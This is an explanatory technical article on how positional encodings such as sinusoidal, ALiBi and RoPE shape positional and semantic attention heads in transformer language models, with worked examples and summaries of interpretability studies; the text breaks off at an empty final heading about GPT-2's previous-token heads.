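# How Positional Encoding Schemes Shape the Attention Heads Transformers Learn

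## What are attention heads, and how do they receive position?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its central computation is attention, which updates the vector representing one token with information from the vectors of other tokens. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and each one is called an attention head. For each token, a head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them.

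Attention by itself ignores order. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an operation on sets. But word order changes meaning in language, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Designers therefore add a positional encoding, which is a vector, rotation or penalty that depends on the tokens' positions.

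Different positional encodings act at different points in the computation, which matters because heads differ in how much they depend on position. A head that always attends to the previous word needs only position, while one that connects a pronoun to a name needs the words themselves and should work at any distance. Most evidence about such heads comes from decoders, the type of transformer behind GPT-3 and its successors, which predicts each token from the tokens before it.

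### One head, step by step

Take the sentence "Dog bites man again" as four tokens, numbered 1 to 4. When a layer begins, the model holds a vector $x_i$ for each token $i$. A head multiplies these vectors by three matrices whose entries come from training:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the token that is attending, and the key $k_j$ belongs to a token it can attend to. The value $v_j$ is what the head copies from token $j$. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, $x_i$ has 512 coordinates, and each layer has eight heads whose queries, keys and values have 64 coordinates each.

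The head then scores every pair. The score, or logit, is the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. The division keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would otherwise push the next step into a region where training hardly moves the weights.

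Before that step comes the causal mask. A decoder must not read ahead, so it sets the logit to minus infinity wherever $j$ is greater than $i$. "Bites" can read "dog" and itself; "again", the last token, can read all four. A softmax turns the remaining logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{a_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

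The model joins the outputs of all heads in the layer, multiplies them by another trained matrix and adds the result to $x_i$. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately before the next layer begins.

Suppose that in the first layer, the logits from "again" in "Dog bites man again" are 2 for "dog", 1 for "bites", 0 for "man" and 0 for "again" itself. The softmax gives "dog" 61 percent of the attention, "bites" 22 percent, and the other two 8 percent each. If the sentence becomes "Man bites dog again" and there is no positional encoding, "dog" has the same vector in third place as it had in first, and therefore the same key. Its logit is still 2 and its weight still 61 percent. The other words also keep their weights, so the weighted sum of the values does not change. The head's output at "again" is therefore identical in the two sentences and contains no information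 about who bit whom.

The causal mask does provide a little information about word order, one layer later. "Bites" can attend to "dog" in the original sentence but to "man" in the reversed one. The vectors for "bites" therefore differ after the first layer, and heads in the second layer can use that difference.

### Six ways to supply order

Write $c_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, the vector that depends only on which token it is, and $r = i - j$ for the offset, the number of tokens from the reading token back to the token it reads. The previous token has offset 1. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, the first-layer logits under the main schemes are:

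| Scheme | Logit in the first layer | What training adds |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | $q_i^\top k_j$ with $x_i = c_i$ | nothing |
| Learned absolute | $q_i^\top k_j$ with $x_i = c_i + p_i$ | one vector $p_i$ per position |
| Sinusoidal | $q_i^\top k_j$ with $x_i = c_i + p_i$ | nothing; a formula gives $p_i$ |
| T5 bias | $q_i^\top k_j + b(r)$ | 32 numbers per head |
| ALiBi | $q_i^\top k_j - m r$ | nothing |
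| RoPE | $(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)$ | nothing |

NoPE, short for "no positional encoding", is the baseline: a decoder whose only source of order information is the causal mask. Irie and colleagues trained such models for speech recognition in 2019. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained text models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch under four schemes and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On sequences of 1,024 tokens, the largest NoPE model reached 13.10, against 13.05 with learned absolute vectors, 12.93 with sinusoidal ones and 12.51 with ALiBi. The gap to ALiBi shrank from 2.21 points at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion. NoPE came last at every size, but never by enough to suggest that the model could not tell the order of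 its words.

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a NoPE model work out how many tokens come before the current one. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict each token's position from the vectors of a given layer. On the NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance in the first layer, but by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors. They also trained models that read in both directions and so have no causal mask. Removing the encoding from these models raised perplexity from about 4 to 147. Because these models also have a different training task, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the mask, but the size of the increase makes another explanation unlikely. When they shuffled the tokens before a chosen token, the NoPE decoder's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about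 11, which shows that the decoder uses order and does not merely store it. This does not prove that the decoder uses the count found by the probe.

Learned absolute encoding gives each position its own trained vector, which the model adds to the token embedding before the first layer. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, May 2017) used such vectors in a translation model without self-attention, to indicate which part of the sentence it was processing. Haviv and colleagues trace trained position vectors back to work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2015. GPT-3 also uses learned position vectors. The table of vectors has as many rows as the longest training input has tokens, so later positions have no vector.

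Vaswani and colleagues tried the learned version and found almost the same translation quality as with their own choice, the sinusoidal encoding of the original Transformer. Here the vector for position $i$ consists of pairs of coordinates

$$\bigl(\sin(i\theta_t),\ \cos(i\theta_t)\bigr), \qquad \theta_t = 10000^{-2t/D}, \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

with $D$ the width of the model. Each pair is a point that moves around a circle as $i$ grows. The fastest pair comes round after about six tokens, while the slowest needs close to 63,000. A step of $s$ tokens turns pair $t$ by the angle $s\theta_t$, wherever the step begins, so a single fixed matrix turns the vector for any position into the vector for the position $s$ tokens on. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for heads to learn to attend by relative position. They also thought that it might carry over to longer sequences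 than those in training.

Relative schemes give the head the offset directly. Shaw and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 with trained vectors for offsets, which the model adds to the keys and, optionally, to the values. In T5, a text-to-text model from Google, Raffel and colleagues reduced each vector to a single number. Each head has 32 trained numbers, one for each range of offsets, and adds the matching number to the logit. The ranges widen as the offset grows, and all offsets beyond 128 tokens share one number. Corresponding heads in different layers use the same 32 numbers. A single layer therefore cannot distinguish 200 tokens back from 2,000, although later layers can build up longer distances from local information.

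ALiBi, or attention with linear biases, uses position biases that are fixed before training. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, August 2021) proposed subtracting $m$ times the offset from each logit after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, where $m$ is a fixed slope that differs for each head. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With $n$ heads, they form a geometric sequence whose first term and ratio are both $2^{-8/n}$, and which ends at 1/256. Press and colleagues chose these values after trying around ten sets by hand, and kept them for other datasets and larger models. BLOOM, the multilingual model that BigScience released in 2022, uses ALiBi.

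Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, uses the circles of the sinusoidal scheme inside the attention head. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) published it in *RoFormer* in April of that year. The head splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $t$ of the token at position $i$ by the angle $i\theta_t$. The matrix $R_i$ in the table represents all these rotations. The angles per token, $\theta_t$, are called the RoPE frequencies and follow the sinusoidal formula with the head's width $d$ in place of $D$, so they range from 1 radian per token down to roughly 1/10,000. The constant 10,000 is the RoPE base, which some later models raise. GPT-J, an open model in the style of GPT-3, was an early language model with RoPE, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma later used it too. By April 2026, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) had described RoPE in *Efficient Matrix Implementation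 for Rotary Position Embedding* as a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

Press and colleagues also point out that RoPE and the T5 bias act in every layer and leave the values unchanged, and they designed ALiBi to do the same. Learned and sinusoidal encodings add position vectors only once, before the first layer, so position enters the values $W_V(c_j + p_j)$ as well as the queries and keys. A first-layer head can therefore copy a token's position along with its content under these encodings, but it copies no explicit position under the other schemes.

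### Where position enters the logit

For absolute vectors, put $x_i = c_i + p_i$ into the dot product and write $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$. Four terms come out:

$$q_i^\top k_j = c_i^\top M c_j + c_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M c_j + p_i^\top M p_j .$$

All four terms must share one matrix $M$. The content-content term matches words with words, as in the head that favoured "dog". The content-position term can make the word "again" favour position 1, whatever word is there. The position-content term can make the fourth token favour verbs, whatever word that token is. Only the position-position term can make token 4 attend to token 3 regardless of both words.

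Researchers have disagreed about which of these terms a model needs. Su and colleagues, who credit the expansion to Dai and colleagues (2019), report that Ke and colleagues examined the two mixed terms and found little correlation between words and absolute positions. He and colleagues held that only the mixed terms can fully capture relative position. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because He and colleagues had replaced the absolute vectors in those terms with relative ones, and words that correlate little with absolute position may still correlate with relative distance.

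Nothing in the expansion obliges the logit to depend on the offset. With a learned table, training has to arrange for position 4 to favour position 3, and for position 5 to favour position 4, through vectors that start out unrelated. Sinusoidal vectors bring some help. Since $\sin a \sin b + \cos a \cos b = \cos(a-b)$, the plain dot product of two of them is

$$p_i^\top p_j = \sum_t \cos(r\theta_t),$$

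which contains only the offset. But the head does not compute the plain dot product. It computes $p_i^\top M p_j$, and a trained $M$ need not keep the property.

The four-way split is also cleanest in the first layer, before heads and feed-forward networks mix content and position. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the split to every layer by assuming that any token vector is the sum of a content part and a position part. The paper presents this assumption as a way to analyse the model, not as a fact about its design. To support it, the paper reports that removing the estimated position part harms performance more than removing a random vector of the same length.

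T5 and ALiBi give a much simpler expression. The content-content term stays as it is and a number joins it that depends on the offset alone:

$$a_{ij} = c_i^\top M c_j + b(r), \qquad b(r) = -mr \ \text{ for ALiBi}.$$

Because the softmax takes exponentials, subtracting a penalty from a token's logit multiplies its weight by a factor less than one. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, each further step back cuts a token's weight by about 39 percent in a head with slope 1/2, and by 0.4 percent in a head with slope 1/256. If the example head has a slope of 1/2, the logit for "dog" in "Dog bites man again", three tokens back, falls from 2 to 0.5, and its share of the attention falls from 61 to 39 percent. In "Man bites dog again", "dog" is only one token back and gets 67 percent. The head therefore produces different outputs at "again" for the two sentences, although the penalty is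 the same for any word at a given distance.

RoPE adds nothing to the logit. It turns the query and the key before they meet, and two lines suffice to show what becomes of the positions:

$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_i^\top R_j\, k_j$$

$$\phantom{(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)} = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j = q_i^\top R_{-r}\, k_j .$$

The lower line follows from the upper because the transpose of a rotation undoes it and the angles of successive rotations add. Each logit therefore depends on positions $i$ and $j$ only through their difference, so moving the same queries and keys a hundred tokens further into a document leaves every logit unchanged.

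It helps to look at one pair of coordinates. Let $\varphi_t$ be the angle from key to query in pair $t$ before any rotation. The logit is then a sum over pairs:

$$a_{ij} = \sum_t \lVert q_i^{(t)} \rVert \, \lVert k_j^{(t)} \rVert \cos(\varphi_t + r\theta_t).$$

The tokens determine the two lengths and the angle $\varphi_t$, and the offset adds a turn of $r\theta_t$. If the query and key point the same way in the fastest pair before this turn, that pair's contribution to the attention score is largest at offset 0, falls to about half (0.54) of that at offset 1, and is negative at offsets 2 and 3 (−0.42 and −0.99). In the slowest pair, the contribution of the same match hardly weakens over several hundred tokens. Trained heads use fast and slow pairs differently. If either vector has length zero in a pair, position has no effect through that pair, whereas an ALiBi penalty applies whatever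 the vectors are.

Su and colleagues called the older schemes additive and their own, RoPE, multiplicative. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) still presents RoPE as the multiplicative way to make attention depend on relative position while leaving the length of each vector unchanged. Gu and colleagues describe the difference using matrices. If the logits are arranged in a square, with one row for each reading token and one column for each token it may read, all pairs with the same offset lie on one diagonal. A matrix whose entries are constant along every diagonal is called a Toeplitz matrix. T5 and ALiBi add a Toeplitz matrix to the content logits, while RoPE multiplies the content logits by one entry by entry, once the coordinate pairs are written as complex numbers.

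The two-line proof for the multiplicative form takes the queries and keys as given, but beyond the first layer those vectors can already carry some positional information, which the causal mask has let in. A RoPE model may therefore still distinguish the start of a document from its middle. Attention under RoPE also need not fade as tokens move apart. Su and colleagues argued that it does, because an upper bound on the logit falls with the offset, but the logit itself does not have to fall with the bound. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved that for any query and any chosen offset there is a key for which attention peaks at exactly that offset. They also showed that the expected logit is zero at every distance when queries and keys are drawn at random from a normal distribution. ALiBi therefore always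 favours near tokens, other things being equal, whereas under RoPE any such preference depends on the vectors that a head has learned to produce.

### Positional and semantic heads

A positional head is one whose attention depends on tokens' positions, not their content. The most studied kind is the previous-token head, which attends to the token immediately before the current one. In "Dog bites man again", it would attend from "again" to "man", from "man" to "bites" and from "bites" to "dog", and it would follow the same pattern for any other four words. Barbero and colleagues show one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model with RoPE. A square plot of its attention shows a bright line just below the main diagonal.

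Other positional heads attend at other offsets. The same paper reports a head in the last layer of Gemma 7B where each token attends to itself, at offset 0, so the line lies on the main diagonal.

A semantic head attends to tokens according to their content rather than their position. The head in the worked example is of this type before ALiBi is applied, since "again" gave "dog" 61 percent of its attention whether "dog" came first or third. Heads in real models are harder to classify. Vaswani and colleagues inspected the attention in their translation model and found that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence. A plot of attention in one sentence can show which word a head attends to, but not whether the head would still attend to that word in another position. A head may well favour both nouns and nearby tokens, and separating the two influences takes a formal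 test.

In a positional head, the content match has to be nearly equal for all words, so that position decides the attention. In a semantic head, the positional part of the logit has to be nearly flat. T5's trained numbers allow both, since training can raise the number for offset 1 far above the rest or make all 32 equal. ALiBi's positional part can't be flat, because even its gentlest slope lowers the logit by a full point at offset 256. A strong match between words can outweigh that penalty, but distance still affects every head's logits. With absolute vectors, a semantic head needs an $M$ that responds to the embeddings but not to the position vectors. In a NoPE model, every first-layer head is semantic because its logits depend only on the words.

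Previous-token heads have been studied so much because they supply the first step of induction, the copying of what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Consider the text "Dog bites man. Dog". A good guess for the next word is "bites". A head at the second "Dog" can easily find the first, since the two have the same embedding, but copying from there would yield "Dog" again. The model needs to copy the token after it, "bites", whose initial vector contains no sign that "Dog" came before.

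At "bites", a previous-token head reads the token one step back and copies "dog" into the vector for "bites". In a later layer, an induction head forms a query at the second "dog" that matches any token whose vector carries the mark "preceded by dog". It finds "bites" and copies it forward as the prediction. The induction head can match by content alone, across any distance, only because the previous-token head picked out offset 1 and no other.

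The mechanism has uses beyond repeated phrases. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add long numbers, with a letter in front of each digit to mark its column. In that format, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. After the model writes "a" in the answer, it has to look up the digits that follow "a" in the two numbers being added. Zhou and colleagues attribute this lookup to induction heads, based on earlier research by Olsson and colleagues (2022).

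## How is a positional head told from a semantic one?

Suppose an attention map of "Man bites dog again" shows a head at "again" giving 70 percent of its attention to "dog". The head may respond to the word "dog", or to whatever word comes just before "again". Changing the word order distinguishes the two possibilities. A semantic head's attention follows "dog" to its new position, while a positional head's attention stays on the third position, whatever word is there.

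Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned this idea into a pair of definitions. They keep the reading token where it is and shuffle the vectors of the tokens before it. Write $\lambda(k,j)$ for the logit that token $k$ receives when it stands at position $j$, so that $\lambda(j,j)$ is a logit in the original order. A head acts positionally on an input if, for every reordering $\pi$ of the earlier positions and every earlier position $j$,

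$$\lambda(\pi(j),\, j) = \lambda(j, j).$$

The logit at a place is then the same whichever token stands there. The head acts semantically (the paper's word is "symbolically") if

$$\lambda(j,\, \pi(j)) = \lambda(j, j),$$

which means that a token keeps its logit wherever it stands.

The table shows the percentage of attention "again" gives to each of the four places, in order. The weights of the first three heads are invented. The last row is the ALiBi head with slope 1/2 from the earlier example, with rounded weights.

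| Head | "Dog bites man again" | "Man bites dog again" |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | 10, 10, 70, 10 | 10, 10, 70, 10 |
| Semantic | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 70, 10 |
| Even | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/2 | 39, 24, 14, 24 | 3, 15, 67, 15 |

The positional head and the semantic head have identical attention weights on "Man bites dog again", so only the other word order tells them apart. The ALiBi head meets neither definition, because its attention follows "dog" when the word moves but is much stronger when "dog" is nearby.

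The definitions describe a head on one particular input. For example, if all the earlier tokens have the same key, every RoPE head acts positionally, because those tokens differ only in position. The definitions also take the vectors that enter the head as given. Urrutia and colleagues note that a NoPE head therefore acts semantically on every input. This holds even beyond the first layer, where those vectors can already carry positional information. A NoPE head that used this information to attend to the previous token would still count as semantic, although it would still attend to the previous position if someone shuffled the prompt's words and reran the whole model.

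### Why a focused head cannot meet both definitions

If a head meets both definitions, putting token $k$ in the place of token $j$ leaves the logit at that place unchanged, so $\lambda(j,j) = \lambda(k,j)$. Moving token $k$ back to its own place also leaves its logit unchanged, so $\lambda(k,j) = \lambda(k,k)$. All earlier tokens therefore have the same logit, and the softmax gives them equal weights. Urrutia and colleagues call this result the exclusion principle.

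Trained heads rarely meet a definition exactly, so the paper also proves a version with errors. Draw $j$ and $k$ independently and at random from the earlier positions. Let $P$ be the average of $(\lambda(k,j)-\lambda(j,j))^2$, which is zero for a positional head, and $S$ the average of $(\lambda(k,j)-\lambda(k,k))^2$, which is zero for a semantic one. The variance of the logits then satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\lambda) \le P + S .$$

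The proof uses the fact that the variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two random draws. Going from $\lambda(j,j)$ to $\lambda(k,k)$ through $\lambda(k,j)$ splits each difference into a positional error and a semantic error. The inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ then bounds the squared difference by twice the sum of the squared errors. For the head in the first worked example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "bites" and "man", the variance is 2/3. That head is exactly semantic, so $S$ is zero and $P$ is 4/3. A head with small $P$ and small $S$ must have nearly equal logits.

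The bound excludes the reading token's own position, so a head that puts 90 percent of its attention there and divides the rest evenly meets both definitions, even though its attention is concentrated on one token. The self-attending head that Barbero and colleagues found in the last layer of Gemma 7B would be hard to classify with these definitions.

### From definitions to scores

Urrutia and colleagues test real models by swapping blocks of text. Their main prompt has 256 short sentences of the form "Alice likes the color Red", each treated as a block, followed by a question about one person's colour. They choose nine evenly spaced blocks, swap them in pairs and record the average attention each block receives from the last token of the prompt.

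Let $d_a$ and $d_b$ be the averages for two blocks before a swap, and $d'_a$ and $d'_b$ the averages at the same two places afterwards. The scores are

$$s_{\text{pos}} = \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\cos\bigl[(d'_a, d'_b),\,(d_a, d_b)\bigr], \qquad s_{\text{sem}} = \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\cos\bigl[(d'_a, d'_b),\,(d_b, d_a)\bigr].$$

$\cos$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The positional score compares the new pair of weights with the old pair, and the semantic score compares it with the old pair in reverse order. The factors $w_{ab}$ sum to one and are largest for blocks with very different attention, because swapping two blocks with equal attention can't distinguish a positional head from a semantic one.

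Swapping "dog" and "man" in the four-token example gives the positional head a positional score of 1 and a semantic score of 0.28. The semantic head's scores are the reverse. The even head scores 1 on both because nothing changes when its tokens move, not because it can switch between positional and semantic attention. The ALiBi head has a positional score of 0.39 and a semantic score of 0.95, so it looks almost purely semantic, but cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors and so misses part of the effect of distance.

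Both scores must be very close to 1 before a head can be called unfocused. If both are 0.99 on a swap, one block received at most 1.33 times the attention of the other. If both are 0.9, the ratio can be almost 2.9, which is a clear preference. Two low scores cannot occur on a single swap, because attention weights are never negative and at least one of the two cosines is therefore always 0.71 or more. The gap between the scores is thus more informative than the height of either.

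In the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers tended to have high semantic scores. Urrutia and colleagues present the negative correlation between the scores as strong support for the exclusion principle. But the formula accounts for much of that correlation, since an uneven pair of weights cannot closely match both the old pair and its reverse. The difference between early and late layers is the more substantial finding, because the formula does not require it.

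Training runs help show what two high scores mean. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on two puzzles. In one, numbers give the distance to the next step, and in the other, matching letters mark the next step. They swapped single tokens, whereas the earlier work swapped blocks, and averaged the scores over many inputs. Both scores began high in every layer because random initial weights spread attention almost evenly, and then they diverged. They call a head pure once one score has settled high and the other low, and accuracy reached its maximum only when the heads were pure.

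Heads in larger models are often less clearly positional or semantic. In Gemma 2, the first head of layer 12 had fairly high positional and semantic scores, which Urrutia, Salas and colleagues attribute to its use of several RoPE frequencies at once. Some tasks require both behaviors. They prove that a simple model with one layer and one head can't find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol if the head acts purely positionally or purely semantically, because it has to match the symbol and also compare positions.

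The scores also depend on the prompt. In the Gemma 2 experiment, semantic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first sentence. As the researchers moved the question towards the last sentence, positional behaviour gradually came to predominate, although the model and its heads were the same. A label such as "semantic head" is therefore incomplete without the prompts used to assign it.

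### Attention at one fixed offset

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, use a simpler measure. They look for heads with marked attention at one offset, which appears in an attention map as a diagonal line, or slash. For a prompt of $N$ tokens and an offset $r$, the average slash score is

$$\text{slash}(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-r}\sum_{i=r+1}^{N}\alpha_{i,\,i-r}\right],$$

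where $\alpha_{i,i-r}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to the token $r$ places back, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. Suppose "bites" gives 90 percent of its attention to "dog", "man" gives 80 percent to "bites", and "again" gives 70 percent to "man". The slash score at offset 1 is then 0.8.

Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant at an offset from 0 to 4 if its score there is at least 0.1. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each and found such heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all of which use RoPE. The threshold is well above the score of about 0.001 that perfectly even attention would give at these offsets, but a head can reach it and still send 90 percent of its attention elsewhere.

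The calculation excludes the first four positions of each prompt because language models give the opening tokens a very large share of attention, regardless of their content. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that a model processing a long stream of text recovered its performance when they kept four initial tokens available, but not when they kept only one or two. They suspect that models use several tokens as sinks because their training texts lacked a consistent first token.

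At offset 1, the exclusion makes little difference, because four entries among 5,999 could add at most 0.0007 to the score. But Cheng and colleagues also search offsets from 500 to 5,000, with a threshold of only 0.001. At offset 5,000, only 1,000 entries remain, so four weights close to 1 would raise the score to 0.004 even without a slash. Sinks can also occur later in a text, where the exclusion does not remove them. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports such sinks at full stops, colons and line breaks.

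A high slash score may reflect meaning rather than position, because neighbouring words are often related. Cheng and colleagues therefore excluded offsets 5 to 499. For offsets below 5, they repeated the measurement on prompts of randomly drawn tokens. Most slash-dominant heads kept more than half their original score, which is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on meaning.

A low slash score doesn't rule out a positional head either. An ALiBi head with slope 1/16 and equal content logits for all tokens meets the positional definition exactly, because position alone determines its attention. Yet in a long text, its largest weight, at offset 0, is only about 6 percent, so its slash score stays below 0.1. A head that always attends to position 1 also has a low slash score, because its attention map shows a vertical line instead of a diagonal one.

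### Does the model need the head?

Block swaps and slash scores describe where attention goes, but they don't show how the model uses the result. A large attention weight may have little effect if the value vector it multiplies is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token attracts strong attention although its value vector has a much smaller norm than those of other tokens. Later layers may also make no use of what a head copies.

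Ablation directly tests whether the model needs a head. The experimenter removes one head's output, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. The experimenter has to remove the output before the layer multiplies its heads' joined outputs by a trained matrix, because that multiplication mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized group of coordinates after this multiplication, when each coordinate already combines all the heads. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effects measured by this code had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

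Huang's test task was a form of induction. The model read four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. It was right 99.5 percent of the time, but accuracy can miss a small loss of confidence, so Huang measured the probability of the correct word instead. Huang chose the five most influential heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads cut the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, compared with 3 percent for heads chosen at random and 5 percent for other heads in the same layers.

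That result shows that the model relies on the five heads, but not that they perform induction. Removing them also harmed the model's predictions in arithmetic, and in a larger rerun the extra harm to copying could have been due to chance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls ablation the strongest available method for finding causes inside neural networks, but also warns that its results are hard to interpret when a head has several roles.

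Setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt the model because later layers were not trained on such an input. An alternative is to keep the head but spread its attention evenly across tokens, so that it no longer selects among them but still copies an average of their values. This tests more directly whether the model needs a positional pattern. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes the method in small transformers, where replacing each attention pattern with its average over the dataset gave the same result as making it even. In models with two or more heads of the type under study, evening out the attention of all of them at once tended to have a stronger effect than doing so one head at a time. A head whose removal changes little may therefore have a substitute elsewhere in the model.

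## How do heads find the previous token with absolute position vectors?

A previous-token head must give the highest logit to the token one position back, wherever it is in the text. With absolute encodings, its query and key matrices have to produce this pattern from the separate position vectors of the two tokens. If those vectors are sinusoidal, the matrices can use the same rotation at every position.

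### Turning the query back one step

Take one pair of coordinates that turns by the angle $\theta$ per token. The addition formulas for sine and cosine give the pair at position $i-1$ from the pair at position $i$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin((i-1)\theta)\\ \cos((i-1)\theta)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin(i\theta)\\ \cos(i\theta)\end{pmatrix}.$$

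The matrix contains $\theta$ but not $i$, so the same trained weights can apply it at every position. Suppose a head's query matrix turns each pair of the position vector back by its own angle $\theta_t$, while the key matrix leaves the position vectors as they are. The query at position $i$ then carries $p_{i-1}$, and the position-position term becomes

$$p_{i-1}^\top p_j = \sum_t \cos\bigl((i-1-j)\theta_t\bigr) = \sum_t \cos\bigl((r-1)\theta_t\bigr).$$

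Every cosine equals 1 at $r = 1$, so the sum is largest at the previous token. Rotating the query back by $s$ steps would put the peak at offset $s$ instead. RoPE heads produce the same sum through a different mechanism.

With one pair and $\theta = 1$, the token "again" in "Dog bites man again" gives a score of 0.54 to itself, 1 to "man", 0.54 to "bites" and −0.42 to "dog". The peak is broad, and a softmax over these scores gives "man" only 40 percent of the attention. If larger weights multiply all four scores by 6.5, "man" gets 91 percent.

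A single frequency also produces false peaks, because the cosine repeats every 6.28 tokens. Offset 7 scores 0.96 and offset 45 scores 0.9998, almost as high as the true peak. With a second pair at a frequency of 0.1, the true peak at offset 1 rises to 2 and offset 45 falls to 0.69. But offset 7 still scores 1.79, and a new false peak of 1.99 appears at offset 64, where both cosines are close to 1 again. More frequencies remove more of these false peaks, but a head can only use a limited number. The position vectors in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues have 256 pairs, and a head with 64 coordinates can carry at most 32 of them. Each pair also takes up two coordinates that the head could have used to match words.

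The derivation proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also leaves out the other three terms of the logit, which involve the token embeddings. The same query matrix acts on those embeddings, so they add noise to the logit unless position and content lie in different directions.

### The position vectors that GPT-2 learns

GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors of 768 coordinates each. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for 90 percent of their variance. In a plot of those three dimensions, consecutive positions form a helix. Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL.

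Each step along a helix is the same rotation combined with the same shift. A commenter on the post suggested that a head could therefore use the same weights at every position to look back a fixed number of tokens, much as it could with sinusoidal vectors. This is consistent with the geometry, but it is only a conjecture about why training produces a helix.

The vectors for the first and last positions lie away from the helix. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that the last one is undertrained, because GPT-2 never had to predict a token after position 1,024. The first position has a special role in many heads.

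*What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) tests how precisely different tables record position. It compares GPT-2 with BERT and RoBERTa, two models that read in both directions and learn by filling in hidden words. Wang and Chen used the first 512 vectors of each table to fit a linear formula that predicts the position and a classifier that tells which of two positions comes later.

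| Position vectors | Average error in position | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.08% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |

Wang and Chen attribute the difference mainly to the training task. A model given the words on both sides of a gap can often fill it using the nearest ones, so it may need only approximate position information. Training details also matter. When they trained a simplified RoBERTa with BERT's smaller batches, its table came to resemble BERT's. BERT's table has a break at position 128 because its training began with texts of 128 tokens and later moved to 512.

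They saw periodic patterns in GPT-2's table but not in BERT's or RoBERTa's. *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) nevertheless found that RoBERTa learns something like the sinusoidal encoding on its own, and that its attention concentrates on nearby tokens at specific offsets. Both results can hold if the waves occupy only a few directions, because comparing whole vectors could miss them while a head's query and key matrices pick them out.

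Decoders don't always learn periodic position vectors either. Among Meta's OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version has them, as GPT-2 does, but the 125-million-parameter version and those larger than 350 million do not.

### How GPT-2's previous-token heads work

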